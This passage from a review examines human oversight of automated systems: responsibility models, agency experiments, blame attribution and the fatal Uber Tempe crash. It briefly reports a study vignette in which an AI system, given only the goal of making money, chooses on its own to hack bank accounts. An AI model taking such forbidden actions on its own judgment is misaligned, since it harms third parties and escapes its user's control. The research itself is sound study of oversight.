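Douer and Meyer apply the model to two versions of the weapon. With the operator in the loop, the weapon attacks a target only if the operator authorises it. With the operator on the loop, it attacks unless the operator aborts. In both versions the operator can also engage an object that the system classified as harmless. The versions differ only in which choice requires the operator to act. An attentive operator with the same information would make the same choices in both, so the entropies and the score are the same.

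A person who supervises an automated system and can overrule it can contribute as much to the outcome as one who decides with its advice, but only if they are awake and have time to respond. Even then, people may not treat the two roles alike. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 400 participants performed a signal detection task. They tended to contribute less to the outcome when they supervised the automation's decisions than when it advised them. Changing a system from advising people to making decisions under their supervision may therefore reduce what they contribute, even if they can still overrule it.

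### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

The model describes what a perfectly rational person would do. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested how real people compare, using students at Tel Aviv University who acted as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. In each trial, a participant saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it represented an intact or defective item. Defective items, 40% of the total, were taller on average, but the heights of the two kinds overlapped. A small red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item.

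Participants gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for rejecting an intact item or two for accepting a defective one. They completed 100 trials with each of two systems, and the first 50 were mainly for practice. Douer and Meyer calculated each person's measured responsibility from their choices. They also asked participants how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it, and turned the answers into a score for felt responsibility from 1 to 7.

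The first experiment had 60 participants and varied how well the people and the systems could tell the items apart. The second had 30 participants, who all worked with the harder rectangles, and varied the system's threshold.

| Experiment | Person | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
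| 1 | Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Less accurate | Accurate, threshold suited to the task | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Less accurate | Accurate, but very quick to signal a defect | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured responsibility was 0.98, and the correlation between measured and felt responsibility was 0.94. Each is based on only six pairs of averages, and values can be highly correlated without being equal. For example, when the system was much better than the person and used a suitable threshold, people contributed more than three times the model's recommended amount.

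The extra contribution made the results worse. In the first experiment, these participants and their system together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone reached 2.3. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and always copy the coloured square. Douer and Meyer conclude that the participants overestimated their own ability compared with the system's. Anyone who used the measure as a target and tried to raise the human share for its own sake could encourage this mistake.

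In the second experiment, the system that was quick to signal a defect caught 99.6% of defective items, but it also showed red for 65% of intact ones. Only about half of its red signals were correct. Participants relied on it less than on the other system, as the model predicts. They also rated its ability to tell defective items from intact ones at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the other system, although both had the same sensitivity. They seem to have judged it less capable because it was set to avoid missed defects rather than false alarms.

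Douer and Meyer also examined how people judge their own share, using mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect runs through an intermediate factor. In both experiments, participants' judgments depended most on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they had actually contributed. They apparently inferred their part more from the quality of the machine than from noticing how often they had changed the result. This worked fairly well in the laboratory, where they learned after every trial whether they had been right. In a job where feedback is rare, someone with a mistaken impression of the machine is likely to misjudge their own part too.

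A system's accuracy seems to affect observers' judgments of responsibility less than users' judgments. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), Douer and Meyer repeated the task with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair worked with the system while the other sat behind and watched. The active participants' measured share was 81% with the less accurate system and 49% with the accurate one, close to the earlier results. They rated their own responsibility at 4.5 and 2.5 respectively, while the observers rated the active participants' responsibility at 4.2 and 3.1, even though they could see every rectangle and every signal. A manager who hears about an accident afterwards usually has much less information.

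### Blame in a dairy control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel that stores milk in 30 large tanks. When a tank runs empty, a sensor alerts the control-room operator, who presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, an electrical fault in one of the sensors triggers an alert for a tank that still contains milk. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk, and after about five minutes the production line starts making green product.

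An operator who suspects a false alert can leave the control room, climb a ladder and look into the tank. This takes about 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. Operators estimated that about 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a given tank was empty.

False alerts are so rare that having the operator check for them costs the factory more than flushing the tank every time. Each tank runs empty 4.8 times a day on average, so the factory gets nearly 3,900 true alerts for each false one. Even when the operator believes that the tank still contains milk, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Checking then has an expected cost of about 748 shekels, compared with about 11 for flushing. By these figures, an operator who checked every doubtful tank would cost the factory around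 290,000 shekels a month and save it about 4,500.

The best policy is therefore to obey every alert. The sensor then completely determines what the operator does, so the operator's causal responsibility is 0. The researchers described three incidents to five staff members and asked each how responsible the operator was for the loss.

| Who judged | Operator flushed a full tank (10,000 shekels lost) | Operator flushed a partly full tank (2,000 lost) | Operator checked a tank that was empty (750 lost) |
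|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Low | Low | Low |
| Shift supervisor | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Quality assurance manager | Full | Partial | Low |
| Chief financial officer | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Production-line worker | Full | Full | Responsible |

In the first two incidents the operator followed the best policy, but everyone except the control-room operator held them at least partly responsible. In the third the operator did not follow it, and most of the staff thought the operator was right to do so. The quality assurance manager explained that she always preferred a check when there was any doubt. Operators who hear such judgements have a reason to check more often than the best policy calls for, since a needless check brings them less blame than a ruined tank.

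Douer and colleagues compare these judgements to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character or ability and overlook their situation. The study had only one person in each role, so it can't show how common the pattern is, and the researchers call the answers anecdotal. Newer experiments are consistent with this pattern. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people assigned more of the cause and the blame to a human than to an AI system even when both had made the same decision. According to the paper, legal decisions about causes often rest on the same common-sense intuitions.

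But the staff may have had a point about the first incident. The shift supervisor had filled that tank about half an hour earlier and was busy elsewhere when the alert came. He thought the operator should have called him. At the average costs, a check is worthwhile once the chance that the tank still contains milk exceeds about 13%. The operator could never put the chance that high from memory alone, but might well have done so after hearing that the supervisor had just filled the tank. The calculation considered only flushing the tank or climbing the ladder to check, and left out calling the supervisor.

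The operator's score of 0 describes the policy of obeying alerts, given what operators usually know. It doesn't settle whether this operator should have asked a question on this occasion. The score also depends on the equipment. If the control-room display showed when each tank was last filled, the operator would sometimes have good reason to overrule an alert, and the score would rise above 0.

### What the model leaves out

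The original model assumes that the person and the system behave consistently enough for long-run averages to describe them well, but people learn, get tired and change how much they trust a machine. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the measure at different times to see whether it stabilizes. They also leave stress and workload out of the weapon example, and they assume that the person and the machine observe unrelated features of the object, such as its appearance and its radio signals.

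The formula's most serious omission for human oversight is the time available for a decision. It gives the same result whether the drone supervisor has ten seconds or ten minutes, unless the modeller lowers the supervisor's sensitivity to account for the rush.

The formula also includes only two parties, the person and the automation. It counts the manufacturer's limits and the colleague's new alert threshold as part of the automation, although people chose them. A low score for the supervisor shows that she had little influence, but it doesn't show whether the rest came from a machine, an engineer or the person who worked the previous shift.

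### Judging a single event

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than 2 billion dollars through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning and something goes wrong. For repeated decisions, Douer and Meyer apply the original formula to records of what people did. One decision is not enough to estimate how often a person departs from a system's advice, so they propose two further measures for single events.

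One measure is the person's share in the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the situation: one from the system's information alone, one from the person's own information alone, and one that combines both in the best possible way. The person's share is 0 if the combined estimate matches the system's and 1 if it matches the person's own. Otherwise, the share is the combined estimate's distance from the system's estimate, divided by the sum of its distances from both.

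The other measure is how reasonable the person's action was. It compares the action's expected benefit with that of the best available action, given what the person knew at the time. The best action scores 1, and much worse ones score close to 0.

In Douer and Meyer's example, a system indicates a signal, such as a fraudulent payment. The probability of a signal is 72% based on the system's information alone, 1% based on what the person has seen, and 8% when the two are combined. The person rejects the system's indication, but the signal turns out to be real. The person contributed 79% of the information behind this wrong decision. The decision still scores 1 for reasonableness because rejecting was the better choice on the evidence, with an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for accepting.

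Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) argue in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that existing attribution methods tend to put too much blame on whoever contributes more to an outcome. They propose structural causal models, which specify how each variable depends on the others, so that an investigator can work out what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Douer and Meyer's example supports separating contribution from blame, since a single number for the person's share would have made a sensible decision look like a serious failure.

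The reasonableness score changes with the units used for the payoffs, because it is an exponential function of the difference between two expected values. In the example, the difference is 16 points, and accepting would have scored almost 0. If the investigator divides all the payoffs by 100, as when counting in hundreds of dollars instead of dollars, the same choice scores about 85%. The score reliably identifies the best action, but the numbers for other actions mean little unless the investigator can justify the scale.

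### The responsibility cliff

These measures for past events still do not account for the time a decision takes. A related problem is that the situation, and the person's ability to judge it, can change during the decision. Saad and Meyer (2023) address this in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*. Their model uses causation strength, a measure of how strongly one thing influences another, to estimate how far the automation moves a person from their original position. They apply it to a choice between two categories in which conditions change over time.

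Saad and Meyer found that automation needs high sensitivity to influence people much, but that high sensitivity is not enough. Even a very good system is unlikely to sway a person who is also very good at the task. The automation has a major influence only with particular combinations of human and machine ability, and a person can move into one of them during a shift. Saad and Meyer describe a "Responsibility Cliff" because the person's causal responsibility is so sensitive to changes in their ability, such as those caused by fatigue.

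For the first inspection experiment, the model predicts that a person working with the accurate system has a share of 47% if they are accurate and 12% if they are less accurate. Someone whose ability fell from the higher level to the lower one during a shift would lose about three quarters of their share, even though their job had not changed. If the delivery company tests its control room only with rested supervisors, it will overestimate how much the drone supervisor contributes at the end of a long night.

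## Do people feel responsible for what a machine does on their behalf?

A drone supervisor whose influence shrinks over a long night may not notice this. She has only her own impression of how much the landings depend on her, and that impression may affect how carefully she checks them. The students in the factory inspection experiments judged their own part fairly accurately, but they had constant feedback. People who hand a task to a machine often see the result much later or not at all. Psychologists have studied whether people still experience such a result as their own doing.

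### The feeling and the judgement of agency

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an event. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes two forms of it. The feeling of agency is immediate and comes before reflection, while the judgement of agency is a considered view of who caused the event. Someone who presses a light switch just as a colleague turns on the same lamp from across the room may briefly feel that they turned it on, then see the colleague and decide that they didn't.

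Researchers measure people's judgement of how far they caused or controlled an event by asking them to rate it. They can't measure the feeling of causing or controlling it this way, because the question makes people reflect. Most instead use intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this in 2002, and also found that people perceive an involuntary movement and its effect as further apart than they were.

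The simplest way to measure binding is to ask people to estimate delays. Suppose a tone always follows a key press by 500 milliseconds. If people estimate the delay at 450 milliseconds when they pressed the key themselves and 520 when a machine pressed it, the 70-millisecond difference is the binding. The comparison is important because people misjudge short delays for many other reasons.

Early studies with computers suggested that automation weakens the feeling of agency. In a flight simulator experiment that Limerick and colleagues review, participants resolved conflicts with other aircraft. The more of the task the computer did, the longer they judged the delay between a key press and the sound that reported the result. In a mouse-pointing experiment, people still showed binding, which means perceiving an action and its result as closer together in time, when the computer helped them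 slightly to hit a target. They showed significantly less binding when it helped them more, even though it was doing what they wanted. In a joystick experiment, however, binding fell with automation only when people missed the target.

The method works best for effects that follow within a second or so. For a simple button press, binding breaks down when the delay exceeds about 650 milliseconds, although the flight simulator study still found it at 2,250 milliseconds. The method is poorly suited to studying cases such as a drone landing a minute after the supervisor's command.

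### Giving an instruction to a computer

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) tested what people experience when a computer carries out their instructions. They ran two online studies and analysed data from 35 people in one and 47 in the other.

In the study with 35 people, pressing a key caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. In half the trials, the participant chose the direction with an arrow key and the voice repeated it. In the other half, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. After each trial, the participant estimated one of the three delays between the key press, the beep, the voice and the square's movement.

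Didion and colleagues suspected that the beep was an unnatural extra step and that nobody cared where the square went. For the study with 47 people, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game where a ghost-shaped character moved left or right and won or lost ten points. When participants could choose the direction, they tried to win the points 99% of the time.

The length of a delay strongly affects how much people misjudge it, so Didion and colleagues corrected the errors for length. A negative corrected error means people judged a delay to be shorter than expected for its length, which indicates binding.

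| Task | Step in the chain | Actual delay | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Key press to beep | 200–700 ms | Below zero |
| Square | Beep to computer's spoken command | 300–700 ms | Not clearly different from zero |
| Square | Spoken command to movement | 200–700 ms | Above zero |
| Ghost game | Key press to computer's spoken command | 300–700 ms | About −42 ms |
| Ghost game | Spoken command to movement | 200–600 ms | About +31 ms, not clearly different from zero |

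Didion and colleagues conclude from the ghost game that people felt agency over the computer's command but not over the movement that followed. Choosing the direction did not detectably change these estimates in either task.

Comparing the corrected errors at each step with zero reveals little. In an ordinary regression, these errors average zero over all the trials, so if they are negative at one step, they have to be positive at another. The difference between the steps is the sounder result, and it was clear in both tasks.

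That difference may have little to do with instructions, though, because people may judge any delay to be shorter when it follows their own key press. In both tasks, the first delay began with the participant's own movement and the last began with a voice. To rule this explanation out, the researchers would have needed trials in which people heard the computer speak and watched the character move without having pressed anything. Participants also never estimated the whole time from their key press to the final movement, which is the interval between a person's instruction and its outcome.

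The missing binding at the last step of the ghost game is also a null result. With 47 people and a p-value of 0.059, the study failed to show that estimates differed from the predicted ones, but this doesn't show that people had no feeling of agency. Every delay in the chain also lasted less than a second. Someone who feels no agency over a movement half a second after a computer's command will plausibly feel none over a delivery that goes wrong three hours later, but this is an inference. Didion and colleagues caution that they can't show their results apply to personal agents or remote surgery.

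The findings on judgement are easier to interpret. In the ghost game, participants also rated how much they had caused the character to move, from 0 to 4. When they had chosen the direction, most said they were largely the cause. When they had pressed the space bar, most said they were not, whether they had won or lost points.

Pressing the space bar did cause the character to move, since nothing happened until someone pressed it. Participants seem to have judged instead whether they had decided where it went, and they were right about that. The drone supervisor might likewise regard a landing as her own doing if she picked the spot, but less so if she pressed a button marked "find a safe place", though the customer whose garden the drone lands in may see no difference between the two.

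### When only one option is left

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied a job much like the drone supervisor's. The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. When something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, a sound signalled that control was passing to them. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

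One group could choose from all six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the system always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

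Faas and colleagues found that people with only one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six options. They found no significant difference in felt responsibility among those other three groups. People with one option also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash, could have prevented it, had foreseen it or had understood it. These ratings correspond to the causal and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility.

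The one-option group took less responsibility themselves but did not clearly assign more to anyone else. Participants rated the developer's responsibility about the same in all four groups. Their ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed only between the groups with one and six options, and Faas and colleagues treat these ratings as broadly unchanged. People who had no choice apparently didn't conclude that the developer had chosen for them.

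People can lose four of six options without feeling noticeably less responsible, which is encouraging for designers. But in this task, having two options instead of six did not measurably improve accuracy, even though the AI system had removed four wrong answers. The only people who decided faster and more accurately than the rest were those given a single option, who only had to decide whether to accept it.

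The design has several limits. Most participants were not drone experts, nobody was in danger, and the main measure was a single statement rated once. Faas and colleagues chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small decline from six options to two. The groups also differed in more than the number of options. People with one option had mostly seen the AI system's choice succeed until the last video, whereas the others had made more mistakes of their own. The one-option group may therefore have felt less responsible partly because a system they had learned to rely on had suddenly failed.

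The crash in the last video was unavoidable, so people with six options had no more power to save the drone than people with one. They still felt more responsible, presumably because they didn't know that the other five actions would have failed too. A company could exploit this by adding buttons that do nothing useful, and its overseers might then accept blame for accidents they could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

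### When the machine could have acted instead

An overseer may also have a full choice of actions but share them with a machine that could act first. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, asked people to stop a growing circle. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the most. They did some trials alone and others with "Bobby", a computer program shown as a smiling face. Bobby was set to step in on 30% of the shared trials, and only when the circle was close to its maximum size.

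After each trial, participants rated their control from 1 to 100. They also held down a key to reproduce the delay they had perceived between the tone that marked the stop and the circle's change of colour. Le and colleagues analysed only the trials in which the participant, not Bobby, had stopped the circle. They divided each reproduced delay by the real one, so a lower ratio means stronger binding. The later experiment added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

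| Experiment | Condition | Rated control (1–100) | Reproduced delay ÷ actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 people | Alone | 68.7 | 0.98 |
| 123 people | Bobby could act | 63.5 | 0.91 |
| 102 people | Alone | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| 102 people | Bobby watched | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| 102 people | Bobby could act | 62.0 | 0.84 |

Participants felt less in control when their partner, Bobby, could have acted, even though they had stopped the circle themselves with the same key and had just received a message confirming it. Bobby's presence alone did not have this effect. Le and colleagues attribute this to diffusion of responsibility. People have to consider what the partner might do, which makes their own decision harder and leaves them feeling less in control of it.

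Binding changed in the opposite direction. Le and colleagues suggest that people had more of a choice when they worked with Bobby, because they could have left the circle to him, and that choosing to act strengthened their feeling of having caused the result. The evidence for the change in binding is much weaker than the evidence on ratings. In the combined data, the difference in binding was about three times as likely if Bobby's ability to act had an effect as if it had none, compared with over a thousand times for rated control. Binding also did not differ significantly between when Bobby watched and when he could act.

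In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without AI support, with an aggressive AI or with a cautious one. They reported less responsibility with either AI than without one. Their implicit sense of agency was higher in morally difficult trials than in the others. Because that rise came from moral difficulty and not from AI support, the study doesn't show that AI support pushes the two measures in opposite directions, though it is often read that way.

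Both studies suggest that people report less control or responsibility when a machine takes part, even when the person makes the final move. This is a concern for on-the-loop roles. The drop in Le's experiments was modest, at 5 to 10 on a scale of 100, and participants lost only points.

### Does binding measure agency at all?

*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) found that people's reported agency can almost disappear without any change in average binding. Woolford and Suzuki recruited 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor, and used it to press one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds. They analysed the time estimates of 41 students.

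Students controlled the cursor alone, with the other student, or with a computer. Under shared control, the cursor sat halfway between the two partners' positions, and the motors pulled each student's hand towards it. The computer chose a button at random and never switched to another, so it more or less dragged the student's hand through the press.

On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated their own agency at an average of 2.6 when they acted alone, 0.2 with another student and −2.2 with the computer. But their estimates of the time before the tone, averaged over the three delays, did not differ significantly: about 495 milliseconds alone, 518 with another student and 488 with the computer. As binding is usually interpreted, this means that students whose hands a machine had moved felt as much agency as students who had moved freely.

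Woolford and Suzuki think that binding mainly reflects how well a person can predict an effect from their movements and sensations. The button felt the same in all three conditions and the tone always followed it. They cite an earlier experiment in which people showed binding after passively watching a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. Other researchers have found binding between causally linked events that involve no intentional action.

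Woolford and Suzuki's main finding is also a null result, and they always ran the conditions in the same order. Binding was related to reported agency when students worked in pairs. One partner usually led the movement. Students who felt they had pressed the button intentionally showed stronger binding, relative to their own estimates when alone, than those who did not. Nearly everyone reported low agency with the computer, so Woolford and Suzuki could not make the same comparison there.

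Studies of artificial partners have had inconsistent results. An older experiment that Limerick and colleagues describe found binding with a human partner but none with a computer partner, even when participants knew that they had caused the tone themselves. Le and colleagues found somewhat stronger binding with an artificial partner than without one, and Woolford and Suzuki found no difference. The tasks differed, and one theory might yet explain all three results. Until one does, nobody should certify or reject an oversight arrangement based on whether its users show binding. The inconsistency also weakens the more pessimistic reading of Didion's studies, since the lack of binding at the last step may mean only that a voice is a poor cue for when a ghost will move.

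Ratings also have problems, since people may misremember or say what seems expected. But they at least concern whether people consider themselves responsible for the outcome, which is what matters for oversight.

### How observers assign responsibility

Other people's views matter too, because an overseer may have to answer to them. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments in which a total of 780 participants read about a hospital's AI triage system that wrongly classed a patient as low priority, and the patient died as a result. Participants then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

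In some versions the system needed the nurse's authorisation (in the loop), in others the nurse could only intervene (on the loop), and in others the nurse had no control once the system was running (out of the loop). People rated the nurse's responsibility very similarly in the first two cases, and their ratings changed sharply only when the nurse was out of the loop. Ratings of the IT staff and the board followed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

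The larger experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but held the nurse no less responsible. If the public thinks this way, better evidence that a system was badly designed may lead people to blame those higher up more without blaming the operator less. A moral crumple zone could therefore persist even after a thorough investigation.

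The way people instruct a system has a large effect on how observers judge who or what caused the outcome. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado asked people about an AI system that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. In one version the user told it to hack the accounts, and in another the user asked it only to make money and the system chose the method.

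| What the user specified | User as cause (0–100) | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the method | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Only the goal | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Observers held users much more responsible when they had specified what the system should do, just as Didion's participants saw themselves as the cause when they had chosen the direction. They blamed a user who gave only an innocent goal about as much as one whose AI system had chosen its own goal. This is understandable if the user had no idea that hacking was possible, but it would be too lenient towards someone who suspected it and kept the instruction vague for that reason.

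The user's rating also depended on how many other parties the story mentioned. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, people saw the user as less of a cause, while their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. When they instead described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that carried out the plan, the rating of a user who had given only the goal fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. An accident report that lists every component of a system could therefore make the user look less responsible, even if it contains no new information about what the user did.

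People made these judgements online about invented cases, and where the samples are described, most participants were in Britain or the United States. The results suggest how others might judge an overseer, but not whether the overseer would deserve that judgement.

### Feeling responsible and acting responsibly

The evidence is mixed on whether people who feel more responsible also act more responsibly, partly because experiments measure different kinds of conduct. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) used a game in which each puff of air into a virtual balloon earns money, but a burst balloon earns nothing. Participants stopped earlier when a computer did the pumping. Balloons that didn't burst averaged 14.8 puffs, compared with 17.0 when participants pumped by hand.

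In another experiment, Chen and Zhang varied how much of the starting action the computer took over. As the computer took over more, participants' ratings of their control fell from 5.1 to 3.8 out of 7. They also took slightly less risk at the higher levels of automation. When the researchers instead made the computer's warnings more reliable, participants felt more in control and pumped further. Chen and Zhang conclude that automation affects risk-taking through the sense of agency.

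This conclusion goes further than the data. Participants rated their control after each balloon, so a bigger balloon may have made them feel more in control, rather than the other way round. A reliable warning is also a good reason to keep pumping until it appears. And caution is not the same as responsibility in this game, because only the player stood to lose. If every bursting point in the hand-pumping experiment was equally likely, the best plan was to stop after 22 or 23 puffs, so stopping earlier usually meant giving up money.

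People seem to behave worse with automation when the harm falls on someone else. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants, who acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. According to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*, participants broke the rules more readily the less they had to explain to the machine, and stating only a goal was enough to weaken their restraint. Together with the results on specific instructions, this suggests that vague instructions let people get a result they want without feeling responsible for it. That remains a hypothesis, because the delegation experiments measured how people behaved, not how responsible they felt.

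*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* comes closer to testing it. People decided how much money to transfer to someone else and could involve an AI system in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. Those who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it, although they may have formed this opinion afterwards to excuse their choice. People who generally care more about others used the AI more often than selfish people, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid. If so, hiring conscientious overseers won't be enough to prevent them from shifting responsibility onto a machine.

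People can also make good decisions while feeling less responsible for them. The people in Faas's experiment who felt least responsible made the best decisions, because the AI system had already made those decisions for them. If it had removed the right action instead, they could only have avoided a mistake by rejecting its choice. Across all four groups, participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. An organisation could not have learned from these people's accuracy or felt responsibility whether they were overseeing the system. It would have needed to test them with a faulty recommendation.

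Ratings of felt responsibility are therefore most useful alongside a measure of actual influence, such as the calculated share. Overseers who feel fully responsible but can hardly change an outcome may accept blame that belongs to someone else, while those who feel uninvolved may see too little reason to check outcomes they often change. If the drone supervisor says a landing was her doing, her manager still has to find out whether another spot was available and whether she had enough time to choose it.

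## How should oversight roles be divided, and what does the law require?

A criminal court may have to decide whether an overseer had a real chance to prevent an accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't assign fault, examined decisions made long before the crash as well as the last few seconds.

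### Who decided what before the Tempe crash

Uber's engineers installed their system in a Volvo that already had collision warning and automatic emergency braking. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber deactivated both without fully replacing them. If Uber's system calculated that it could no longer avoid a crash, it would not brake hard to soften the impact, because the engineers relied on the operator to do that. They also built in a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres because they were concerned about false alarms. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that they had made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

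Uber's managers then sent the cars onto public roads without adequate procedures for assessing risk and without staff trained in safety management. Some months before the crash, they cut each car's crew from two operators to one. They did little to check whether operators were watching the road, or to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. The NTSB also found that Arizona's transport department had supervised the testing too loosely.

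Vasquez put her phone at the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip and kept looking towards it. The police concluded that she was watching a television show. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when the system detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at 72 km/h and was more than 100 metres from the point of impact. The system never recognised her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely. Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

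David Shepardson of Reuters reported that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's relatives soon after the crash, and in 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminally charging the company.

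### Was the safety driver a moral crumple zone?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it instead of the person.

In one sense the term doesn't fit Vasquez, because she had more control than it usually implies. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Her responsibility also comes from her earlier choice to put the phone there, which nobody made her do. She was in a much better position than a drone supervisor with ten seconds and twelve aircraft to watch.

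But the NTSB also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. If it is typical, Uber could have predicted that some operator would stop watching. Yet the company relied on the operator's attention as the main protection when its own system failed to prevent a crash. Vasquez controlled the car during those seconds, but she had no say in whether the Volvo's brakes were active or whether a colleague sat beside her.

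So she deserved some blame and also took blame that belonged to others. The term describes how the punishment was distributed better than it describes her control over the car. Anyone using it should therefore separate two questions that the definition conflates: whether the operator could have prevented the harm that day, and whether it was reasonable to expect a person in that job to stay ready to do so. The case leaves some doubt about the second question, because watching a show on a phone goes well beyond letting attention drift.

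### Matching responsibility to ability, authority and control

Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study cooperation between drivers and automated cars, proposed in 2012 that designers keep ability, authority, control and responsibility consistent with one another. Ability is having the skill and resources to do something. Authority is permission to do it, and control is actual influence over what happens. Responsibility includes the duties a person is given beforehand and what they must answer for afterwards. Nobody should have more responsibility than their ability, authority and control allow them to meet.

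A mismatch often arises unintentionally, when somebody changes one of the four and leaves the rest alone. When Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, it relied more on the operator. When it took away the second operator, the remaining one had more to do and nobody to notice a lapse. On paper, the operator's responsibility was still to supervise the car. In the drone control room, the colleague's change to the wind alert reduced the supervisor's ability to land a drone safely but left her authority and duty the same.

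The opposite mismatch, control without responsibility, deserves as much attention. The colleague controlled something that affected every later flight but had no duty to follow up on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapon programmers likewise had ability without a matching sense of responsibility. Relieving an overloaded operator of blame doesn't fix this, because someone else still has to take over the duty.

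When a person is expected to do more than they have the means to do, an organisation can give them more means or expect less of them. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's own warning and braking systems available while Uber's driving system was in use, which the NTSB said reduced the risk. The operator still had to watch the road but was no longer the only safeguard in an emergency.

### Layers of oversight

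Someone has to notice such mismatches, and the operator rarely can. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for assigning this work. It separates a task layer, in which people and an AI system do a job, from an oversight layer, in which people monitor the job and intervene. Each layer includes technology, people and an organisation with its own rules, time and resources. The layers consist of roles, so one person may belong to both.

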